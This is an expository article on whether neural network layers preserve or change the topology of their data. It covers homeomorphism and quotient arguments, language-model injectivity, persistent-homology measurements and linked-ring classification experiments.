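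The post acknowledges that layers can lose information. Photographs of an upright cat from every angle form a sphere in the space of images. A classifier may flatten this sphere to a line or a point, because the angle matters little to the label. The distribution therefore keeps its topology from layer to layer only as long as no layer merges different inputs.

The post's stronger claim is that the layers follow a continuous path from the input's geometry to the output's, in steps of roughly equal size. TristanTrim offers this as a hypothesis to explore, but it is not yet testable because the post gives no way to measure the distance between two geometries. It would be easier to check a looser prediction that early layers of an image classifier are easiest to interpret visually, late layers are easiest to interpret through labels, and middle layers are the hardest to interpret.

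Commenters corrected two errors in the post. One was the claim that a monotonic activation function does not fold space. The user silentbob pointed out that ReLU is also monotonic, and TristanTrim changed the condition to "strictly monotonic", meaning always rising or always falling.

The other correction was to the weaker claim, which was originally that a network's output space is a subspace of its input space. The user AprilSR objected that gluing the two ends of an interval together makes a circle, but no part of an interval is a circle. For example, a ReLU network with one input and two outputs can map an interval onto the outline of a triangle, which is topologically a circle, with both ends of the interval at the same corner. The revised claim is that the output space is a quotient space of the input space.

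### Why the quotient claim constrains little

A quotient space is formed by gluing together all the points that a function f sends to the same output. In the quotient topology, a set of outputs is closed, meaning it contains its own boundary, if the set of all inputs that f sends into it is closed. The claim is that this topology matches the ordinary one, in which closeness in the output space determines which sets are closed.

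The claim is true for every continuous function on a compact set of inputs. Pixel values between a fixed minimum and maximum form such a set. The proof is short:

1. Let C be a set of outputs, and let P be the set of all inputs that f sends into C.
2. If C is closed, then P is closed, because f is continuous.
3. Conversely, if P is closed, it is compact, because it is a closed part of a compact set.
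4. A continuous function sends compact sets to compact sets, so C is compact and therefore closed.

The two topologies therefore have the same closed sets. The proof does not use training, labels or meaning, so the claim also holds for a network with random weights and for one that gives the same output for every image. Without compactness the claim can fail, as it does for the earlier map from the interval [0, 2π) onto a circle. That map glues no points together, so the quotient is still an interval.

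Gluing can also create topology. Joining the two ends of an interval makes a circle, which has a loop that the interval lacked. The post's heading "Each layer does nothing or throws something away" is therefore true of information but not of topology. A loop of activation vectors need not come from a loop in the data.

Another commenter complained that if the output is given the quotient topology, every network is automatically continuous and "topology really is getting you nothing". TristanTrim conceded that the definition yields nothing immediately, but replied that it leads to better questions, such as whether every image that gets a high cat score is definitely a cat. That is a good question, but its answer depends on which images a particular network puts in a region. The quotient claim does not help to answer it, because the claim also holds for a network that gives every image a high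 cat score.

### Language models that give each prompt its own vector

Language models need a different treatment because prompts are discrete. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformer language models are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different vectors at the last token.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, random starting weights and a finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps. The network's components must also be analytic, a strong form of smoothness that GELU has and ReLU lacks. For two prompts s and s′ and weights θ, the proof looks at the squared distance between their last-token vectors:

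h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, and randomly chosen weights have zero probability of landing in that set. A polynomial in one variable behaves the same way, since it has only finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere. So it is enough to find one choice of weights for which the two vectors differ. If the prompts differ in their last token, the network can pass on that token's embedding. Otherwise, one attention head can copy information from the first position where they differ.

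There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that make any pair collide also has measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a gradient-descent step cannot move the random weights into such a set with positive probability, so the result still holds after training.

They also looked for collisions in six language models and found none among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. Their algorithm recovers a prompt from its vectors by trying possible tokens at each position, from left to right, until one reproduces the observed vector. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, in an average of 28 seconds each, but it needs a vector for every position, not just the last.

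The theorem concerns exact real numbers, but computers round them. GPT-2 Small's last vector has 768 numbers. If each uses 16 bits, there are about 10³⁶⁹⁹ possible vectors but about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts of the maximum length of 1,024 tokens, so some of those prompts must produce the same vector. Nearly all prompts of that length are gibberish, so a search among ordinary prompts is unlikely to find two that share a vector.

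Injectivity also does not determine which points are near each other. In a finite set of prompts, every prompt is an isolated point, so any function on the set is continuous, and any injective function is a homeomorphism onto its image. A program that gave each prompt a random vector would almost surely pass the same test. In the invented rectangle, swapping the points for kitten and dog makes dog the nearest neighbour of cat, but the four words stay distinct, so the theorem allows both arrangements.

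The theorem also does not restore Olah's argument for transformers. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that the separate components are not injective on the whole continuous space. Normalisation, for instance, can send vectors of different lengths to the same point. The paper correctly concludes that the information is still present when a probe fails, but extracting it may require a search through the vocabulary at every position, so it may not be readable in any useful sense.

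*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no exact collisions between prompts and also measures how well models keep them apart. It uses co-Lipschitz constants, which are lower bounds on how far apart a map keeps two points relative to their original distance. In the worst cases, these constants can shrink considerably with longer prompts and with coarse rounding of the model's numbers. They are more informative about neighbourhoods than injectivity is, but they depend on a choice of distance.

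### Olah's later view

In May 2025, Hacker News users discussed *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), an essay based on Olah's article. The commenter colah3 called the article "my 2014 blog post", which identifies the commenter as Olah. Olah wrote that topology had been useful in places but had brought little progress after a decade of trying to understand networks. According to Olah, two other ideas had worked much better: that concepts correspond to directions and that networks connect these concepts into circuits.

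This is a researcher's judgement about which tools were productive, not an experimental result, but the mathematics helps explain it. Adding one unit removes the obstacle in the disc-and-ring example, and real layers have thousands of units. A homeomorphism also preserves too little structure to identify a concept.

Another user, srean, similarly objected that telling a tabby cat from a tiger requires scale, which topology ignores. The essay's author replied that distances in the raw data are unreliable, since a picture of a Coca-Cola can may be close to one of a stop sign in pixel space. But this is a reason to look for a better distance, as Syrota and colleagues did with the pullback metric, and not necessarily to give up on distance.

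Olah also wrote that linear representations need not conflict with the manifold hypothesis, and the circle of months, which lies in a plane, is compatible with both.

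## How trained networks change topology

Olah's theorem assumes exact arithmetic and invertible weights. Many layers break these assumptions, and computers round numbers, so the theorem does not determine how a trained network changes the topology of its data. Researchers have therefore tried to measure the change by estimating Betti numbers at every layer. Their estimates depend heavily on how they turn a finite sample of points into a shape.

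### Counting the holes in six points

Six points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring points are 1 apart, points two steps apart are 1.73 apart, and opposite points are 2 apart. We join every pair of points within a distance r of each other, then fill in every triangle and every solid whose corners are all joined.

| Distance r | Links | Filled triangles | Pieces | Loops | Voids |
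|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 1.73 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.73 to 2 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 or more | 15 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the links connect all the points, the number of independent loops is links − points + 1. At r = 1 there is 6 − 6 + 1 = 1 loop, and no triangle fills it. At r = 1.73 there are 12 − 6 + 1 = 7 loops, but the eight triangles fill them all. Together, the triangles form the surface of an octahedron, which encloses a void.

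A circle has no void, so this one is an artefact of the joining rule. Persistent homology helps to show this, because the loop lasts from r = 1 to 1.73 and the void only from 1.73 to 2. The difference is much clearer with 60 points, where the loop lasts from 0.10 to 1.73 and the false voids only from 1.73 to 1.78. A chart of these intervals is called a barcode.

Computing the right Betti numbers from a sample requires the sample to be dense. A theorem by Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger guarantees them if every part of the shape lies close enough to a sample point and the scale is small compared with the radius of the shape's tightest bend. A network can stretch a shape until the sample is too sparse to meet these conditions.

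### Three datasets with known holes

In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) built three datasets with known topology. Each dataset has two classes that no flat boundary can separate. The Betti numbers below count pieces, loops and, in three dimensions, voids.

| Dataset | Class A | Betti numbers | Class B | Betti numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discs | nine discs | 9, 0 | a larger disc with nine holes, which the discs of A occupy | 1, 9 |
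| Linked rings | nine solid rings | 9, 9, 0 | nine solid rings, each linked with a ring of A | 9, 9, 0 |
| Nested spheres | nine hollow spheres | 9, 0, 9 | a larger sphere around each sphere of A and a ball inside it | 18, 0, 9 |

They trained networks of four to ten layers until the networks classified every training point correctly and misclassified only about 0.01% of new points. For each design, they trained at least 30 networks from different starting values. They then passed points from class A through each network and estimated the Betti numbers after every layer.

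The networks nearly always reduced the data to one piece with no holes. In one small ReLU network, trained to pick out five discs in a square, the number of pieces from the second layer to the eighth was 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1. Networks with ReLU simplified the data fastest and those with tanh slowest. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, fell in between. The loops of the linked rings lasted longest, especially with tanh.

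Shallower networks made most of the change in their last few layers, and networks below a certain depth were hard to train. Width mattered less than depth. On the discs, a narrow network simplified the data sooner than a wide one, and a layer of only three neurons caused a large drop in topological complexity. Width made little difference on the other two datasets.

Naitzat and colleagues conclude from these results that networks operate by changing topology. They suggest that ReLU outperforms tanh because ReLU is not a homeomorphism, and that complicated data need many layers because each layer can simplify the shape only a little. The claim about depth has some independent theoretical support. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that deep ReLU networks can form decision regions with exponentially more separate pieces than networks with one hidden layer can.

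### Handwritten digits at three scales

Nobody knows the true topology of real data in advance. Naitzat and colleagues trained ten-layer networks to tell handwritten zeros from other digits, after reducing each image to 50 numbers. The table gives the total number of pieces, loops and voids among the zeros at three scales.

| Activation | Scale | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
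| tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 408 | 266 | 145 | 9 |
| tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| tanh | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Leaky ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 340 | 108 | 16 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 199 | 27 | 6 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the smallest scale, the network appears to simplify a very complicated shape. At the largest scale, the zeros form a single blob from the start, so there is nothing to simplify. The first layer of the ReLU network also removes 326 of the 525 features at the smallest scale, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that early layers leave topology mostly unchanged.

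ReLU also ranked above tanh on three other datasets, which covered pulsars, banknotes and faults in electric motors. For example, the ReLU network left the data for genuine banknotes in one piece, while the tanh network left it in two.

### Why the tanh results cannot be taken at face value

Most of the networks had hidden layers of equal width, such as 15 neurons each. With tanh and invertible weights, each of these layers is a homeomorphism onto its image, so the true Betti numbers cannot change before the last layer, although the measured ones did.

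Naitzat and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and attribute the change to rounding. A computer stores tanh(x) as exactly 1 when x exceeds about 3.5 in a common 16-bit format, or about 19 in double precision, so points beyond that limit can merge. But tanh also squeezes large values together well below the limit, without merging them. In double precision, for example, 3 and 4 become about 0.995 and 0.999.

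The results for leaky ReLU are harder to explain by rounding. The version in these experiments multiplies negative numbers by 0.2, so multiplying them by 5 undoes it exactly. It is therefore a homeomorphism, like tanh, but it does not flatten out for large values. Since both functions preserve topology, that property cannot explain why the Betti numbers fell faster with leaky ReLU than with tanh.

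The method of measurement is a better explanation. Naitzat and colleagues linked each point to its 14 nearest neighbours (35 for the three-dimensional datasets) and defined the distance between two points as the smallest number of links between them. They then joined points at most two links apart (the threshold was set at 2.5). They chose these values because the resulting Betti numbers were correct for the input, and used the same values at every layer. Computing a full barcode at each layer would have taken far more computation.

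With this distance, a layer that only enlarges or shrinks the whole cloud causes no error, because every point keeps the same neighbours. But uneven stretching can make the method give wrong results. Suppose eight points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, 7, 8, 9, and each is linked to its two nearest neighbours. The graph has two pieces, which is correct if the points come from the intervals 0 to 3 and 6 to 9.

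Now suppose a layer doubles the length of the left interval and shrinks the gap to a third. The points move to 0, 2, 4, 6 and 7, 8, 9, 10. The nearest neighbour of 6 is now 7, so the graph has only one piece. The layer is a homeomorphism, so the two intervals are still separate, but the sample has become too sparse to show the gap.

The number of connected pieces in a class also provides a check on the measurements. Layers are continuous, so a layer computed exactly cannot increase this number. In tanh networks, the measured number sometimes rose from one layer to the next, so at least one of the two measurements must have been wrong.

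The topology of the nested spheres does have to change by the last layer, because that layer has only two outputs and a hollow sphere cannot be flattened into a plane without some of its points overlapping. In the earlier layers, the tanh and leaky ReLU results show that the parts of a class move close together relative to the spacing of the sample. This is a change in distances rather than topology, though it may be all a classifier needs.

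### Rank loss and overlapping pieces

ReLU can change topology exactly, so we can ask in which parts of the input space a ReLU network does this. The network divides that space into convex cells and applies one affine map on each cell. The rank of the map is the number of dimensions it preserves. Beshkov and Einevoll (2024) argue in *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations* that topology can change only in cells where the rank is lower than the number of dimensions the data need.

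The proof considers one linear map at a time, so it misses the case where different linear maps send separate pieces of the input to the same place. For example, a network with one input can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The slope is −1 on the left and 1 on the right, so neither cell loses rank. But the network maps both the interval from −2 to −1 and the interval from 1 to 2 onto the interval from 1 to 2, which merges two separate pieces into one.

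*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2025) corrects the claim. Topology can change when the network's map on a cell loses rank or when the images of different cells overlap. If the part of the data inside each cell is convex, only the overlaps can change the Betti numbers, because flattening a convex piece gives another convex piece, which has no holes.

This suggests a way to count holes without choosing a distance between activation vectors. For a data point in one cell, Beshkov uses linear programming to look for a point in another cell with exactly the same output. Gluing together all the points that share an output gives the shape of the output, and its Betti numbers follow from the known shape of the input. In a test on curves, persistent homology found a false loop where the two ends of a curve came close together. Beshkov's method found no loop,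 because the network had not mapped the two ends to the same point.

Beshkov then repeated the experiments on the three synthetic datasets with somewhat smaller samples. The Betti numbers again fell rapidly under the original method, but fell much more slowly under the new one for every type of feature. Low-rank cells were rare, so ignoring them probably made little difference. Much of the early simplification that Naitzat and colleagues reported therefore seems to be geometric, even in ReLU networks.

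The slower curves are also approximate. The method examines only cells that contain data points and lie fairly near each other, so it can miss places where the network glues the data together. It can also detect a merger that does not affect the data, because the matching point in the other cell may not belong to the dataset. Large networks have so many cells that the method requires too much computation.

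### Networks that have to reconstruct their input

A classifier can discard anything that does not affect the label, but a predictive coding network can also be used to generate inputs. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the network adjusts its activities until the prediction errors are small. If the label is held fixed, the same process can generate an input that matches it.

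*Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (Shaw, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained such networks, with eight hidden layers, to at least 99.9% accuracy on the nine discs. It summarised when the pieces merged by averaging the layer numbers, weighted by how many pieces disappeared at each layer. For example, if the counts at layers 0 to 3 were 9, 9, 5 and 1, four pieces would disappear at layer 2 and four at layer 3, for an average of 2.5.

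By this measure, predictive coding networks merged the discs 3.6 layers later than ordinary networks of the same size. Wider networks also merged them later, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.79 depending on the activation function. Networks that merged the discs later reconstructed inputs more accurately (a correlation of −0.58 between merging layer and reconstruction error).

This is expected if reconstruction requires the network to keep the discs apart. However, Shaw and colleagues use the same neighbour graph and fixed scale as the earlier study, so they may also be measuring how close the discs are. The way they summarise the counts makes this problem harder to notice. If the count of pieces falls and later rises, they keep the lower value, on the grounds that merging is irreversible. But if merging is irreversible, a later rise is a sign that the pieces never merged.

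On handwritten digits, the networks again seemed to simplify the data gradually, but only at a narrow range of scales. Smaller scales left the set of images in fragments, and larger ones joined them all at once. The reconstructions of digits were too poor to use.

*Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations* (Shahidullah, 2022) describes an earlier and much smaller experiment that compared tanh with ReLU on a twisted torus. The torus kept its topological features for more layers with tanh, but noise disrupted the measurements, and Shahidullah calls the results inconclusive.

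### Why narrow networks cannot unlink two rings

Linking gives a cleaner test than Betti numbers, because one can prove what a network can and cannot do. Imagine one ring lying flat and another standing upright through it:

first ring: (cos t, sin t, 0)

second ring: (0, 1 + cos s, sin s)

Their linking number is the number of times the second ring passes through a flat disc filling the first, with crossings in opposite directions given opposite signs. The second ring meets the horizontal plane at (0, 2, 0), outside the disc, and at (0, 0, 0), inside it. It passes through the disc once, so the linking number is 1 or −1, depending on the direction of travel around each ring.

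If a flat plane separates two rings, each can shrink to a point on its own side without touching the other, so their linking number is 0. A network that ends in a linear classifier must therefore bring the linking number to 0 to classify every point correctly. Ren and Lim prove that a plain network with three units per layer and a monotonic activation function cannot do this, however many layers it has.

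The proof considers each possible step. An invertible matrix can change only the sign of the linking number, not its absolute value. A monotonic activation function also preserves the absolute value, by the same sliding argument that applies to the disc and the ring. The remaining matrices flatten space in some direction, and these always make the rings collide.

To see why, suppose that a flattening matrix kept the images of the two rings apart. Sliding the second ring along v would not change its image, so it could never hit the first ring, since their images would then touch. But after sliding far enough, the second ring would lie on the other side of a plane from the first, and the linking number would be 0. The linking number cannot change unless the rings touch, so the rings were never linked.

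### Unlinking by folding

A residual network escapes with the fold that separated the disc from the ring, |x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x). For the two rings above, four folds and one reflection are enough:

1. Replace y with |y|. The first ring becomes a half circle, (cos t, |sin t|, 0), and the second stays the same because its y is never negative.
2. Replace y with 1 − y. The rings are now at (cos t, 1 − |sin t|, 0) and (0, −cos s, sin s).
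3. Replace each coordinate with its absolute value. This gives (|cos t|, 1 − |sin t|, 0) and (0, |cos s|, |sin s|).

On the first ring, y + z − x equals 1 − |sin t| − |cos t|, which is never more than 0. On the second, it equals |cos s| + |sin s|, which is never less than 1. The plane y + z − x = 1/2 therefore separates the two rings.

The folds solve the problem by discarding information. The first step maps the points at angles t and −t on the first ring to the same point, so the ring no longer has a hole. A classifier doesn't need to distinguish these two points because they have the same label.

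Ren and Lim show that attention can fold a space, as GELU can. But models that must be invertible and keep the number of dimensions fixed, such as normalising flows, cannot unlink the rings, however many layers they have.

### Accuracy on linked rings and spheres

Ren and Lim tested whether this matters in training. They sampled 6,000 points from two slightly thickened rings and trained networks with three units per layer, using 30 random starts for each depth.

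| Network | Average accuracy, 3 layers | Average accuracy, 8 layers | Best run at any depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 84.3% | 63.1% | 92.8% |
| GELU | 89.3% | 91.1% | 100% |
| ReLU with skip connections | 97.5% | 97.5% | 100% |

The theorem concerns what is possible, so the best runs are the relevant ones. No plain ReLU network got close to 100% accuracy, while some networks of both other types reached it. The averages also reflect how hard the networks are to train. With 20 layers, ReLU and GELU networks both averaged little better than guessing.

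The theorem rules out only a perfect score, so it does not explain why ReLU stopped at 93%. A network could score higher by misclassifying one short stretch of a ring, because it could then separate that ring as if it were cut open. The 93% limit therefore also depends on the training method.

Measurements inside the networks support this explanation. In the best ReLU network, the smallest distance between the two rings fell from 0.83 at the input to zero within two layers, so the rings collided. In the best GELU network, the linking number was 0 after the first layer. The smallest distance fell to 0.11 at that layer, then grew to 1.41 by the last layer.

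The advantage is less consistent in higher dimensions. Ren and Lim repeated the test with pairs of linked spheres in five dimensions, using five units per layer. The table shows the best accuracy across 100 runs.

| Network | 1 pair | 10 pairs | 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.6% | 87.9% | 80.2% |
| ReLU with skip connections | 100% | 85.4% | 80.9% |
| GELU | 98.8% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Swish | 97.0% | 91.6% | 84.3% |

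With one pair of linked spheres, even a network that cannot unlink them makes few errors, because they interlock in only a small region. With ten pairs, skip connections gave no advantage, although they make unlinking possible. Wider layers helped much more. In a test with ten pairs in seven dimensions, plain ReLU networks averaged 88% accuracy with seven units per layer, 95% with 14 and 99.7% with 49.

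### Linked classes in photographs

Ren and Lim also looked for links between classes of photographs in CIFAR-10. They reduced each image from 3,072 numbers to three, connected nearby images of the same class to form loops, and calculated the linking numbers between loops of different classes. They found links between deer and dogs in 10 of 11 runs, but between frogs and ships in 2.

They then trained image classifiers on both pairs with seven activation functions. Without skip connections, networks using any of the three non-monotonic functions distinguished deer from dogs more accurately than networks using any of the four monotonic ones. The best accuracy was 90.8% with a non-monotonic function and 89.6% with a monotonic one, a gap of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for frogs and ships. With skip connections, the advantage on deer and dogs disappeared, as the theory predicts.

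This is weak evidence that links made the photographs hard to classify. Deer also look more like dogs than frogs look like ships, and accuracy on frogs and ships was already near 98%, which left little room for a gap. The links also depend on the reduction to three dimensions. When Ren and Lim used random projections instead, they found links in 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs of classes, and frogs and ships were linked in 11 of 20 projections.

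A more basic difficulty is that two loops can be linked only in three dimensions, since a fourth gives them room to slip past each other. In general, shapes of dimensions m and n can have a nonzero linking number only in a space of m + n + 1 dimensions. To be linked in the original pixel space, two classes would need dimensions that add up to 3,071, far more than researchers expect for photographs of deer and dogs.

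Ren and Lim call the evidence suggestive and describe the links as a property of the three-dimensional projection. They report that classifiers more often confuse classes that are frequently linked, with a correlation of about 0.48. The average distance between classes, a much simpler measure, predicts confusion almost as well, at 0.41.

### What a network loses by merging a class

If a network merged the nine discs into a single point, later layers would have no information about which disc an input came from. This loss is harmless if the network only has to decide whether a point belongs to class A, but it would be serious if the discs stood for nine breeds of dog and a later layer had to identify the breed.

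Beshkov and Einevoll found that the task affects how much a network discards. Before training, the local maps for real digits in a handwritten-digit classifier had a rank of about half the layer's width. After training, their rank in the last hidden layer was close to 7, the low end of published estimates for the dimension of the data.

In another experiment, networks were trained on the sum of the squares of 20 numbers. Some had to give the exact sum, while others only had to say which of a few bands it fell into. Training reduced the average number of active neurons, which limits the rank, when there were two or three bands, but increased that number when the network had to give the exact sum. A network that only identifies the band can map inputs with different sums to the same vector if they fall in the same band, which a network that gives the exact sum cannot do.

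Predicting the next word lies somewhere between these tasks. It is a form of classification, with one class for each token, and contexts that call for the same token may have similar final vectors. But a language model outputs a probability for every token, and two contexts with the same final vector would get the same probabilities. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" therefore need different final vectors, although both call for the name of a city. Earlier layers may also have to preserve other details, because attention passes their vectors on to later tokens, where those details may affect the prediction.

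So there is little reason to expect a language model to reduce its data to a few connected pieces without holes. Measurements are needed to tell whether its layers simplify topology in some other way.

### Topological measurements in transformers

*Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-IV* (2026) tracked Betti numbers in the layers of a transformer during training. Connected pieces dominated at every layer and every stage. There were only a few loops, all short-lived, and almost no voids.

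The number of pieces is weak evidence of the shape here, because at a small enough scale every sampled point is its own piece, whatever shape the points come from. The lack of lasting loops and voids is more informative, but they would also be missing from a sparse sample, and no feasible sample is dense in the roughly 20 dimensions that Mabrok estimated for language models.

What a loop could mean depends on which vectors researchers choose as points. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) takes the last token's vector from each of 250 prompts, so a loop would be a relation among prompts. It compares barcodes from successive stages of training, using straight-line distances. *TIPS* (2026) uses the vectors of all the tokens in a single question, so a loop would be a relation among the parts of that question. The number of loops varies with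 the question and the layer, and can be zero.

Comparing the counts at two layers also does not show whether a loop in one is the same loop as in the other, but a method called zigzag persistence can. *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026) describes linking each prompt's vector to its four nearest neighbours at every layer, then inserting between each pair of adjacent layers the structure that the two share. A loop that survives in this shared structure counts as the same loop in both layers.

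This still relies on a neighbour graph, so uneven stretching can add or remove links without changing the topology. A known loop, such as the months of the year, would be a better test than an unlabelled cloud of prompts. Researchers could check whether its twelve points keep their order from layer to layer, and whether the model's answers change when an intervention breaks the loop.
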